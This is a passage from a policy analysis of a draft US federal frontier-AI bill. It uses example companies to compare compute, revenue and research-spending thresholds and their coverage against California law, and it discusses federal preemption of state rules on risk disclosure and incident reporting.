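| Start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending | 3 × 10^25 | Presumed in scope | Outside | Outside |
| Software company with $600 million in AI revenue and $150 million in research spending | 2 × 10^25 | Presumed in scope | Outside | Covered |
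| New venture with no revenue and $1.2 billion in research spending | 2 × 10^26 | Presumed in scope | Light duties | Covered |
| Start-up with $100 million in revenue and $700 million in research spending | 1.5 × 10^26 | Presumed in scope | Light duties | Outside |

The company in the second row is the kind that Sacks says he wants to protect, and the size condition would exempt it. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a company could make many such runs before its research spending reached $1 billion. Sacks's objection would be sound if the bill used compute alone, but with the size condition it applies mainly to companies like the one in the third row, which earns a lot from AI and trains models well behind the frontier. Congress could exempt such companies by raising the revenue threshold or letting a company show that its model is no more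 capable than older ones.

The dollar amounts are fixed, so more companies will eventually pass them as the industry grows. A legislature could raise the amounts periodically or limit the rule to a set number of the largest developers. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10^25, but a few large developers may make many of them, so the number of regulated companies could be fewer than 165.

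The size condition also covers newly funded firms that a revenue threshold misses. The new venture in the fourth row has only light duties in California because it has no revenue, but its research spending would bring it under the framework immediately.

The main drawback appears in the last row, where a start-up with a model above 10^26 operations would fall outside the federal rules because it is below both dollar figures. It currently has light duties in California. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These subjects are central to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If the override applied even to developers that the federal law exempts, the start-up would have neither state nor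 federal duties.

Congress could avoid this by overriding state law only for the companies the federal law covers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026.
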